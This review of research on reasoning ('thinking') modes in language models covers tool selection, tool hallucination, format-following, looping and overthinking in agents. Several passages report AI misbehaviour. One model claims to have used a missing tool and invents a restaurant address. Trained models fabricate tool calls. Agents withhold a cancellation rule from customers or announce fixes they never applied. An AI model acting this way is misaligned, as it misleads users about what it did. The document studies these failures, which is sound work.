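Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, calculated how well different kinds of stopping method could perform if they always made the best choice. They tested six reasoning models, including Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on mathematics, science and coding questions. For each question, they recorded 16 runs, stopped each run at many points and generated 16 answers from each point, so that one lucky answer was less likely to count as a success.

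With full thinking, the models averaged 72.3%.

| What the method chooses | Highest possible accuracy | Thinking budget needed to match full thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to think, for each question | About 73% | 71.4% |
| A token cap, for each question | About 76% | 35.0% |
| A stopping point, for each run | About 81% | 14.2% |

Even a perfect on-off switch for thinking would have raised accuracy by less than one point. Most of the possible gain requires a different stopping point for each run, because two runs on the same question can go wrong at different places. The researchers tested three practical methods, one of each kind, including ThinkBrake, and none reached the highest accuracy possible for its kind.

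These limits don't apply directly to tool calls. Without thinking, the models averaged only 36% on these questions, so there was rarely a reason to turn it off. On BFCL, removing thinking lowers accuracy much less, and a good way of switching between thinking and not thinking might save most of the tokens with little loss of accuracy.

Guan and colleagues also show that picking the best stopping point in hindsight can exaggerate the harm from overthinking. With 16 answers per stopping point, full thinking was on average 9.0 points less accurate than stopping at the best point. With four answers per point, the gap grew to 11.1 points. The original ThinkBrake study appears to have used one answer per point, so its 8.4-point gain is probably too high.

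### Choosing from thousands of tools

BFCL gives the model a short list of functions, but an agent may have to find its tools first. *ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a collection of about 16,000 tools. The model could search up to eight times, with five results per search, and then had to list the tools needed for the request. Because this takes several turns, it is a less clean test than a single call, although the model never runs the tools it chooses.

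The researchers compared three models with thinking on and off. They scored each list of tools by precision (the share of listed tools that were correct) and recall (the share of correct tools that the model listed). F1 combines the two into one score from 0 to 1.

| Model | F1, thinking off | F1, thinking on | Recall, off to on | Precision, off to on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.443 | 0.392 | 0.492 to 0.400 | 0.430 to 0.408 |
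| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.461 | 0.268 | 0.490 to 0.275 | 0.466 to 0.280 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.423 | 0.388 | 0.475 to 0.400 | 0.410 to 0.411 |

Thinking lowered F1 for all three models. Dai and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning broadened the request or led the search away from the functions it needed. But for the 14B and 32B models, precision hardly changed while recall fell, which suggests that they listed fewer tools. They may have stopped searching too soon or rejected tools they had already found. Precision and recall both fell for the 27B model, and its scores don't separate wrong choices from runs that ended without a usable list.

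None of these models is small, and the study has no error bars. The closest evidence for small models comes from two that the researchers each trained twice for this task, once with a reasoning step before each search and once without. Reasoning lowered F1 from 0.531 to 0.496 for the 4B model and from 0.513 to 0.462 for the 7B model. The reasoning often just restated the request, perhaps because the training rewarded finding the right tools but didn't reward good planning.

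Even so, reasoning helped both models slightly on requests that combined tools from different categories. F1 on these requests rose from 0.284 to 0.327 for the 4B model and from 0.294 to 0.302 for the 7B. Across all requests, the 4B model also produced an exactly correct list slightly more often with reasoning (33.1%) than without it (31.6%).

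## Switching thinking on and off in other agent tests

Outside the GAIA and BFCL studies, the effect of thinking depends on what a test measures. When small models reasoned first, they were more likely to misuse or invent a tool, but most of them got better at following instructions about the form of an answer. Results for large models were also mixed. Nearly all of these comparisons are weakened because a model with thinking off may still reason in its ordinary output.

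### Requests with no suitable tool

Tool hallucination means calling a tool that doesn't exist, or using an irrelevant tool as if it fitted the request. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, measured it with requests that no model could complete. They took 296 tools, from web search to financial transactions, and had GPT-4o write two requests for each. In one test, the request names the tool, but the model has no tools. In the other, the request describes the task without naming a tool, and the model has one unrelated tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

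A model asked to use a tool it doesn't have should report that the tool is missing. When asked to use a missing restaurant-address tool, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

| Model | No tool: thinking off | No tool: thinking on | Unrelated tool: thinking off | Unrelated tool: thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | 32.1% |
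| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |

These are the percentages of responses that another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged to be hallucinated. DeepSeek-R1 also had to count direct answers as hallucinations, even if they mentioned no tool, so the rates include some plain fabrication.

With an unrelated tool available, the 8B model's count rose from 107 requests to 168. If the two sets of responses are treated as separate samples, the 95% interval for the rise is about 13 to 28 percentage points. The 32B model's rise of four points could easily be chance, and so could the 8B model's rise from 12 requests to 16 when it had no tools. The 4B row compares two separately trained models, Instruct and Thinking, so differences in training may account for some of that gap.

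The prompt may also have contributed to the 8B result. In the unrelated-tool test, reasoning and non-reasoning models got different instructions. Those for reasoning models included an example thought that began from a successful function call, which could encourage a model to expect one. When no tool was available, both kinds of model got the same one-line prompt. Yin and colleagues compared seven pairs of models or modes this way, the largest with about a trillion parameters, and the reasoning model or mode had the higher rate in every pair. If reasoning made no difference, all seven pairs would differ in the same direction less than 2% of the time.

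Qi's 1.5B model also invented more functions at long reasoning budgets. But thinking can prevent the same error, as it did when the GAIA agent recognised that it had no video tool.

### Training a model to reason before it calls tools

Training had a much larger effect than the thinking switch. Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on synthetic tasks that require several tools. Before this training, the model hallucinated on 34.8% of the requests that came with no tools. The rate was 41.4% after training without a reasoning step and 90.2% after matched training with one. When an unrelated tool was available, the model trained with reasoning hallucinated on every request.

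The reasoning version also earned a higher reward on the tool tasks themselves. A developer who looked only at that reward would choose the model that almost never reports a missing tool.

Tool training alone can't explain the gap between the two versions, since both had it. But each synthetic task came with the tools it needed, so the training never rewarded a model for declining. Reasoning may have helped the model learn to find some tool to call, which the training did reward. Adding impossible requests to the training tasks would test this explanation.

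However, it would not explain why hallucination also rose steadily when the researchers trained the model on school mathematics problems without tools. They tested whether the model had become worse at following instructions in general and concluded that this couldn't account for the rise.

They also looked for a cause inside the model by scoring, from 0 to 1, how similar its activations were before and after training. After the mathematics training, similarity stayed above 0.9 on mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in some layers on the missing-tool requests. This suggests that the training disturbed how the model processes tool requests. But after the tool training, the activations shifted by similar amounts on ordinary tool tasks and on mathematics, so a disturbance specific to tools is a doubtful explanation for the 90.2% rate.

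Telling the trained model not to use tools it didn't have lowered the rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and fabricated responses lowered it to 55.8%, but also cut the reward on tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34. Checking tool names against a list wouldn't stop an agent from using a real calculator for a weather question, or from making up an address without calling a tool.

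### Following instructions about the answer

IFEval uses 541 prompts to test whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format. It is the closest thing to a direct test of output-format drift, the failure in which the GAIA agent returned a heading instead of a country code.

Qwen reports IFEval scores in both modes for four small models.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
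|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.1 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.2 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 61.2 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-2507 | 83.4 | 87.4 |

Thinking helped three of the four models, the 2B model most, but lowered the 0.8B model's score by 8.1 points. With 541 prompts, neither the 2B model's gain nor the 0.8B model's drop is likely to be chance. The 4B scores again come from separate Instruct and Thinking models.

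The 0.8B model's loss may come more from unfinished responses than from misunderstood instructions. With thinking on, it scored 11.9% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. The simplest explanation is that many of its responses contained no readable answer, and such responses would also fail most IFEval instructions. But thinking raised the model's MMLU-Pro score from 29.7 to 42.3, so a developer who chose the mode by exam results could end up with more format errors.

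IFEval prompts are short and need only one response. An agent has to follow the requested format after reading several pages of search results, and it may run out of calls before it answers. The scores suggest that thinking doesn't generally make small models worse at following format instructions, but they are weak evidence of how well a model keeps to a format at the end of a long run.

Qwen ships the 2B model with thinking off, but both tool-calling scores on its model card are for thinking mode. In the card's example agent, the line that would turn on thinking is commented out, so a developer who copies the example gets an agent in a mode for which the card gives no tool-calling scores.

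### Tool use under many constraints

*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests tool use and instruction following together. Its 200 tasks average about nine tools and seven kinds of constraint each, such as a limit on tool calls, a rule about which tool must come first, or a required length for the final answer. A program checks the constraints after every step and reports any violations to the model.

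The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved without breaking a single constraint, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 14.2 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5 | 14.8 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 7.0 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
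| Kimi K2.5 | 10.7 | 7.7 |

None of these models is small. Thinking raised the scores of seven of them, though by less than one task out of 200 for Gemini 3 Pro and o3. Those two are reasoning models, so turning thinking "off" may only have reduced their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower with thinking on, but the drop is within the variation between runs, so only Kimi K2.5 clearly did worse.

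Ye and colleagues attribute the losses to overthinking. With thinking on, Kimi and Claude sometimes rewrote values the prompt had specified. When the program reported an error, they might also change a value that was already correct, so the errors continued.

Thinking also changed which constraints a model broke. With thinking on, GPT-5.1 broke limits on particular tools less often but exceeded the overall limit on calls much more often. The researchers suggest that it planned its use of the restricted tools more carefully but also explored more. An average score would hide these opposite changes. If small models behave the same way, an agent with thinking on may need a stricter guard against extra calls even when its overall score has improved.

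Thinking also did not reliably help models respond to feedback. Four of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, corrected noticeably more of their violations with thinking on, but the others did not, and some corrected fewer. Ye and colleagues think these models used the extra reasoning to commit further to a wrong approach. This matters for the guards that return an error message and let the agent try again, because they depend on the model using the message well.

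### Agents that talk to users

*Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted* (Li, Oh and colleagues, February 2026) reports on agents that help a simulated user with shop orders, flight bookings and phone settings over several messages. Again, none of the models is small. The smallest of the seven, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has about 30 billion parameters.

In the study's main test, the agent had a "think" tool that only records a note, and the prompt instructed the agent to call it before every other action. The study didn't use the models' built-in thinking modes. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro are already reasoning models, though, so for them the test may have compared one round of reasoning with two.

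Forced thinking lowered 17 of the 18 scores across six models and three sets of tasks. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved, on the flight tasks. Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 58% to 20% on the 50 flight tasks, but many of the other changes were tiny. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 44% to 42% on the same set, a difference of one task.

Li and colleagues argue that thinking made the agents tell users less. In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose from a larger order, but the shop could only cancel whole orders. Without forced thinking, the agent explained this, and the customer decided to keep the order. With forced thinking, it asked the customer to confirm the cancellation without mentioning the rule. The customer agreed, and the task failed.

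The researchers found that nearly all the models volunteered less information when they had to think first. This probably explains some of the failures, but it fits poorly with the largest one, Gemini-2.5-Pro's. That model wrote an average of 0.42 long messages per task without forced thinking and 0.34 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5's score on flight tasks also fell by eight points, although it wrote about as many long messages with forced thinking as without it.

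They then tried a prompt that told agents to share as much information as possible, which raised the average scores of three models by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The gains show that sharing information helps, but these agents weren't using the think tool, so the test doesn't show that sharing repairs the damage from forced thinking.

A later version of the study describes the think tool's usefulness as unstable. With GPT-5 playing the user, a GPT-4o agent completed 56.2% of shop and flight tasks without the tool and 51.3% with it. The agent completed 53.1% with a version of the tool focused on what the user needed to know. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that version did slightly worse than one focused on the next action.

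GAIA agents have no user to talk to during a run, so this failure can't affect them. But a sub-agent reporting to an orchestrator has a similar job. The thinking sub-agents in January's Olympics run also left out a needed fact, but their reports were already long, so more text would not have fixed the problem.

### Does switching thinking off stop the reasoning?

An on-off comparison is easiest to interpret if the model doesn't reason when thinking is off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for six models, of which only Qwen3-4B is small. They collected the text each model wrote before its answer and had GPT-5.5 judge whether it contained any step of reasoning about the question. On a sample of 600 responses, five human annotators agreed with GPT-5.5 98.8% of the time on average.

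The table shows how often the two smallest models wrote visible reasoning with thinking off. In the "direct answer" rows, the prompt also told them to give the final answer without any reasoning.

| Model and prompt | Yes-or-no questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 1.3% | 49.3% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, direct answer | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary | 0.0% | 37.1% | 99.6% |
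| Qwen3-32B, direct answer | 0.0% | 0.7% | 56.7% |

The open-ended questions were all mathematics problems. On these, turning thinking off removed the separate thinking block but not the reasoning. In one response, the 4B model wrote 84 words of algebra before its answer.

Mathematics calls for intermediate steps, but the form of the answer also affected how often a model reasoned visibly. Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and gave them to Qwen3-32B with thinking off. It reasoned visibly in 37% of its responses when it had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, 87% when it chose from a list and 90% when it had to produce the number itself.

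Stopping the reasoning altogether can greatly reduce accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the instruction to answer directly cut the 32B model's accuracy from 93.4% to 44.4%. The 4B model stayed at 90% because it didn't follow the instruction and worked through the problems anyway. When the researchers wrote the start of its response so that it had to answer first, its accuracy on open-ended questions was only 18.6%, and it usually reasoned after answering.

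Lei and colleagues didn't test tool use or conversations of several turns, so their figures can't be applied directly to agents. But GAIA questions are open-ended, and an orchestrator with thinking off could well write a few sentences of planning before its first search. If so, the GAIA studies compared more reasoning with less, and a small difference between the settings wouldn't mean that reasoning has little effect. With thinking "off", an agent might even write something close to the two dozen words that worked best in Qi's tests. Qi's tests separate the settings more clearly, because the program controlled how much the model wrote before the call.

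One comparison in the same study is an example of how token limits can distort results. On MATH, a set of competition problems of the kind where thinking usually helps, Qwen3-4B scored 55.3% with thinking on and 69.1% with it off. Responses with thinking on were limited to 4,096 tokens, which is often too few for a Qwen3 model to finish reasoning about a hard problem. The limit with thinking off was only 1,024 tokens, but those responses were much shorter. The 235B model, which had 8,192 tokens in both settings, scored only 2.6 points lower with thinking on.

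Sampling settings can differ as well. For text tasks, Qwen recommends a stronger penalty on repeated tokens for the 2B model with thinking off than with it on, so a developer who follows the advice changes the penalty along with the thinking mode. Researchers could check for these problems by publishing the sampling settings, the number of runs cut off in each mode, and all the text the agent wrote before each tool call.

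## Why small reasoning models loop and fail to stop

An agent can fail to finish in two ways. It may repeat the same sentence within one block of reasoning until it runs out of tokens, so it never writes a tool call or an answer. Or it may finish each block normally but keep making tool calls that bring it no closer to an answer, as in the Whitney Museum run. Text loops are better understood. Small models seem to get stuck in them mainly because they haven't learned the next useful step well enough, and more random sampling reduces the loops without correcting what the model learned. One hypothesis is that repeated tool calls have a similar cause, but the usual remedies for text loops have not reduced them.

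### How often models repeat themselves

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models the 60 AIME mathematics problems from 2024 and 2025. They collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. They counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

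The table shows how often six of the models looped at temperature zero, where a model always takes the most probable token.

| Model | Answers that looped |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

The two OpenThinker3 models learned to reason from text written by a teacher model, QwQ-32B. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. The gap between the smaller model's 30% and the teacher's 4% therefore suggests errors in what the smaller model learned.

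Models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the 20 easiest. But the Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on problems they could solve. They often found the answer and then kept announcing that they were about to present it.

For *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 tasks to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They found no significant link between looping and model size. This seems to contradict the finding about size, but they counted two kinds of loop, which behaved differently.

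| Model | Repeated digits | Repeated statements |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |

In both families, larger models repeated statements less often, which agrees with the AIME results. But larger Qwen3 models repeated digits more often, so their total repetition hardly changed. Training also matters, since Qwen3-8B repeated statements far less often than the 32B distilled model.

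Models loop more often on these tasks than in normal use. On SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, Qwen3-8B looped on only 2.5% of questions.

### Why the easy step wins

Temperature changes how strongly a model favours its most probable next token. If the model gives token $i$ a probability $p_i$, at temperature $T$ the program samples it with a probability proportional to $p_i^{1/T}$. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability towards the most probable token.

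Pipis and colleagues use a simple proposition to explain why low temperatures cause loops. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the training text takes the next useful step with probability $1-p$ and goes back over something already written with probability $p$. Going back is easy to learn, because it looks much the same in every problem. The useful step is different each time, and the model can't tell which of $n$ candidates is the right one. Training rewards a model for matching the text it sees, and the best match available to this model is

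$$q_{\text{repeat}} = p, \qquad q_{\text{each candidate}} = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and five candidates, repeating keeps its probability of 0.3, while each candidate gets 0.7/5, or 0.14. Repeating is therefore the model's single most likely choice, even though the training text made progress 70% of the time. If we treat each step as one choice, the temperature formula gives these probabilities.

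| Temperature | Repeat | Each of the five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

With three candidates, each gets a probability of 0.23, so repeating is more likely than any one of them. If the model could narrow them down to two, each would get 0.35, and it would make progress even at temperature zero.

Raising the temperature to 1 stops the endless loop but doesn't teach the model which step is right. If attempts were independent, the model would need about seven on average to take the right step, compared with 1.4 for a model that had learned the task.

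Pipis and colleagues tested this by training a small model from scratch to walk through a graph. Each walk led from a start point to a junction with five paths, one of which ended at the goal. At every point, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. The model learned everything except which path to take at the junction. At temperature zero, it mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of walks, while picking a path at random would have succeeded 20% of the time.

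In another version, the training walks sometimes went down wrong paths. The model trained on these walks reached the goal in about 72% of its own walks at temperature 1, but they averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. When the researchers shortened the paths, which made the right one easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

Similarly, on a real problem about sorting letters into pairs, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating how a pair of letters forms a word. The researchers cut its reasoning just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that only one contained an idea that would help solve the problem, compared with 34 of 50 when QwQ-32B continued from the same text. At temperature 1, OpenThinker3-1.5B's count rose to eight.

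### Recurring errors and growing confidence

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the graph task, each training walk took one of the five paths at random and returned to the start after each dead end. The model learned to give each path a probability of roughly 20%, but its small errors persisted, and the same path had the highest probability on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. At temperature zero, the model therefore kept entering the same dead ends. It went down its most-used path an average of about 12 times per walk and reached the goal only 44% of the time.

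Here, raising the temperature increased the success rate to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were as short as a perfect learner's. Randomness works well when the model's probabilities are only slightly wrong, because a small amount is enough to make the model try something else. Training on walks that slightly favoured untried paths also removed the loops, even at temperature zero.

OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on a problem about divisibility by 22. It reached a contradiction, started again, made the same mistake and returned to the same contradiction several times.

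Once a model starts to loop, each repetition tends to make the next more likely. In two of OpenThinker3-1.5B's loops, the probability of the leading token rose towards 1 as the text repeated. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the graph task by making one in every 1,000 training walks an endless loop. The model then became more likely to jump back to the start with each repetition, whereas the probability stayed roughly constant when the training data had no such walks. A few highly repetitive documents in a language model's training data might have the same effect.

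Duan and colleagues trace the growing confidence to attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The models they studied attended mostly to the very beginning of the text and to the last 128 tokens. When those recent tokens are all repetition, the model has little else to continue from. They also found that the reasoning usually starts repeating before the wording does, with the model making the same few points in different sentences.

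The graph task leaves out much of what happens in real reasoning. Each step is a single token, and the researchers know exactly which steps make progress. In a real solution, a step may take several sentences and have many possible wordings, so its probability is hard to measure. The graph model also never receives new information, whereas an agent does after each tool call. In real reasoning, several causes of looping may also act together. When QwQ-32B continued from deep inside a loop produced by its student model, all five continuations at temperature zero looped too, perhaps because it was following a confused text.

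Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected models after Taehyun Kim alerted them to a programming error in their graph experiments. Some details changed, including how strongly loops reinforce themselves, but the main conclusions did not. The error did not affect the results for the existing language models.

### Remedies for text loops

In its model card for Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen warns that the model is more prone to thinking loops than other Qwen3.5 models and may not finish its response. Qwen gives no figures for this. It advises developers to adjust the sampling settings for their own task and to stream the output so that a program can detect and interrupt loops.

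The warning applies to Qwen's recommended settings, which for text tasks with thinking on are a temperature of 1.0 and a presence penalty of 1.5. These settings already include the two standard remedies for looping, but the 2B model can still loop.

Loops on the AIME problems largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but OpenThinker3's answers were still longer than its teacher's. On the tasks designed to provoke loops, repeated digits persisted even at a temperature of 1.0. Duan and colleagues warn that a high temperature can make reasoning less accurate, which limits how far a developer can raise it.

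A presence penalty discourages repetition by lowering the score of every token that has already appeared. A penalty of 1.5 multiplies a token's probability by about 0.22 before the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If a token in a loop has reached a probability of 99% and none of the alternatives has appeared before, the penalty only reduces it to about 96%. The penalty works better early in a loop, before the token's probability has grown so high.

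Qwen allows penalties up to 2 but says that high values can cause the model to mix languages and perform slightly worse. This may be because a long block of reasoning has already used most common words, so the penalty applies to them but not to unused words from another language.

A token cap guarantees that the text will end, but a looping model uses up the whole allowance first. Qwen recommends allowing 32,768 tokens for most requests and 81,920 for very hard ones, so one loop can waste tens of thousands of tokens. A much lower cap would save tokens but would also cut off reasoning that isn't looping.

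A program can detect loops while the model is writing by applying the rule from the AIME study. If a model gets stuck repeating a 50-token passage, the rule triggers after about 1,000 tokens, long before a cap of 32,768. The threshold has to be fairly strict to avoid flagging harmless repetition. When Pipis and colleagues looked for 10-token sequences that appeared 10 times, the share of OpenThinker3-1.5B's answers that counted as loops rose from 30% to 84%. Nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a solution that reused a long algebraic expression.

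Duan and colleagues tried to detect loops before the wording repeats. Their program uses the model's internal activations to give each sentence a score $x_i$ for how much it resembles a loop. It then keeps a running total,

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

where $r$ is the average score in normal reasoning. One odd sentence has little effect, but a series of them raises the total, and the program gives a warning when it stays above a threshold.

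For Qwen3-8B, the program caught 64% of the loops, on average about 1,800 tokens before the text began to repeat. It also gave false alarms on 30% of the answers that didn't loop, which could be acceptable on tasks where loops are common, but not on ordinary questions. If 25 of every 1,000 answers looped, as on SuperGPQA, and the error rates stayed the same, the program would catch 16 loops and interrupt about 290 answers that weren't looping.

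After the program interrupts a loop, trying again from just before it may not help. In the problem about pairs of letters, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped again in all five new attempts at temperature zero, while QwQ-32B avoided the loop every time. Passing the task to a larger model is therefore a reasonable option, as long as the program removes the repeated text first, since QwQ-32B got stuck when it started from deep inside a loop.

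### Do repeated tool calls have the same cause?

The best evidence on repeated tool calls comes from *DeLoop*, which counts a call as a repeat only if it returns the same result as before. Its main tests use CodeGym, a set of coding problems that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. Qwen3-8B repeated a call in 29.0% of runs when it could see its full history, and in 57.3% when the program summarised older steps to keep the history under about 4,000 tokens.

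The researchers tried several remedies on the agent with the summarised history.

| Remedy | Runs with a repeated call | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (temperature zero) | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
| Repetition penalty of 1.2 | 65.7% | 29.0% | 16.9 |
| Reminder when stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Ending the run when stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
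| Training on its own loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |

The higher temperature and the repetition penalty did not reduce repeated calls. The small increases could be due to chance, since each setting was run only once on 300 tasks, but there is no sign of the large drop that a higher temperature produced in the AIME study.

The measure understates the effect of the reminder and of ending the run, because both act only after the agent has repeated itself, when the run already counts as a loop. Even so, the reminder barely shortened the runs. The prompt that Guo and colleagues used in their genetics workflow ended most loops, perhaps because asking for a summary gave the model a clear way to finish.

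Training worked much better. The researchers collected cases where the agent repeated a call and later did something different, then trained it to prefer the later action. Part of the improvement came from finishing sooner. At points where the original agent had looped, the trained one submitted its final answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%. It still solved about as many tasks as before.

In another experiment, Qwen3-8B chose its next action at 300 points in CodeGym runs, both with and without the record of its latest call. It repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it. Many repeated calls therefore seem to come from lost information, unlike text loops, where seeing the repeated text makes the model more likely to continue it. Lost information can't explain every repeated call, since in about a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call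 that was still in its context word for word.

Other work suggests that agents do copy their own past behaviour. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) started an agent in a maze with four pointless moves in its history: right, left, right, left. When the agent always saw its last six turns, it scored 3.1. The original four moves soon dropped out of view, but by then the agent had made similar moves of its own. When the program periodically cleared all but the latest turn, the score rose to 32.8. The main experiments used a temperature of 0.8, so a fairly high temperature doesn't seem to prevent this copying.

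Across eight environments, Qwen3-8B with thinking off averaged 54.4 with its full history and 68.9 when that history was cleared periodically. But in CodeGym, cutting off the older history lowered the success rate from 31.7% to 18.0%. The tasks may explain the difference. An agent counting servers needs to remember which ones it has marked, while an agent in a maze may be able to get most of what it needs from its current position. Wan and colleagues found that agents paid more attention to their own earlier responses as the history grew, but they don't claim to have shown that this causes the poor performance.

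Sometimes the text and the tool call repeat together. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly announced it was giving up because the system was unresponsive, then made the same tool call to give up. The explanation for text loops seems most likely to apply when the agent writes the same plan before each call, as this one did.

The surrounding program can also cause repetition. *When Agents Do Not Stop* confirmed 68 endless loops in a search of 6,549 agent projects. One planner kept calling the model until it returned a plan the program could read. At temperature zero and with an unchanged prompt, a model could return the same unreadable plan every time. A limit on retries would stop this loop whatever the model returned.

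None of these studies tests the proposition about easy and hard steps on tool calls, so a shared cause remains a hypothesis. *DeLoop* comes closest. At 250 points where Qwen3-8B had repeated a call, the researchers compared the probability of that call with the probability of the action that later broke the loop. The useful action was more probable than the repeated call at only 49.6% of these points. The model might have spread its probability over several useful actions, or it might have lost track of what it had already done. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by keeping the full history in the model's context and measuring the probability of every useful call. If the proposition holds, the useful calls would have a high total probability, but the repeated call would still be the most likely single choice.

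## Overthinking scores from software-engineering agents

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied agents that rely on their own reasoning when they should consult their environment. They scored about 4,000 runs by 19 models for this behaviour, and the models with higher scores solved fewer software issues. But the scores are weak evidence that thinking causes the failures. OpenAI's o1 had a slightly lower overthinking score when it reasoned more, and changing the way it called tools helped it more than raising its reasoning effort did.

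### Three patterns and a score

The runs come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from software projects on GitHub. The agent can read the code, edit files and run tests. At each step, it can act and see what happens, or reason about what would probably happen. Cuadron and colleagues call this choice the reasoning-action dilemma. Acting takes time and fills the context with output. Reasoning avoids both problems, but it relies on guesses about the code that may be wrong.

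The paper describes three patterns of overthinking. In analysis paralysis, the agent keeps extending its plan but carries out little of it. In rogue actions, the agent issues several dependent actions in one turn, often after an error, without waiting to see whether the first one worked. In premature disengagement, the agent ends the task without testing anything, either because it is confident in its fix or because it has concluded that it can't solve the problem. This last pattern resembles the skipped verification in the small GAIA agents.

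Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each run, without being told whether the fix had worked, and gave it an overthinking score from 0 to 10. Scores of 0 to 3 are for agents that always interact with the environment, and scores of 8 to 10 are for those that rely entirely on their reasoning. The length of the reasoning doesn't itself affect the score, since the judge's instructions allow detailed planning that leads to concrete actions.

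The instructions also tell the judge to ignore repetition. In one of their examples, an agent applies the same failed fix three times and scores 0, with the comment "Stuck in a loop is good", because it waited for feedback each time. The score therefore misses most tool-call thrashing.

Four experts scored 20 randomly chosen runs to check the judge, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's. That is about one run per model, which is too few to tell whether the judge is equally reliable for weak and strong models.

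### Why high scores go with failure

Among reasoning models, each extra point on the overthinking scale was associated with a drop of about 7.9 percentage points in the share of issues solved. Among other models, the drop was 15.9 points. Both lines fit the data closely, with $R^2$ values of 0.89 and 0.84, but they compare one model with another. A model's general weakness may lead it to misread error messages, quit early and write bad fixes, which would give it a high overthinking score and a low success rate even if overthinking did no harm.

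Part of the correlation also comes from the scoring instructions, which have the judge penalise behaviour that nearly guarantees failure, even if the judge doesn't know the outcome. An agent that announces a fix without applying it, for example, gets a 10 and will almost certainly fail, as will one that gives up.

Task difficulty could matter too. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs on SWE-bench Verified were 82.5% longer than successful ones with OpenHands, the agent program that Cuadron and colleagues used. A longer run gives a judge more chances to find a bad step. But harder issues probably explain much of the extra length. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) compared passing and failing attempts by the same model at the same step of a project and found that they were about equally long, with a median ratio of 1.05.

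One result from Cuadron and colleagues avoids these problems of comparison. They ran o1 several times on the same issues at low reasoning effort and kept the run with the lowest overthinking score. A single run solved 21.0% of issues, the lower-scoring of two runs solved 27.3%, and the lowest-scoring of three solved 30.3%. Picking a run at random would have left the rate at about 21%, so the score helps predict success when the model and the issue stay the same. That could be only because runs that ended with an untested fix received higher scores.

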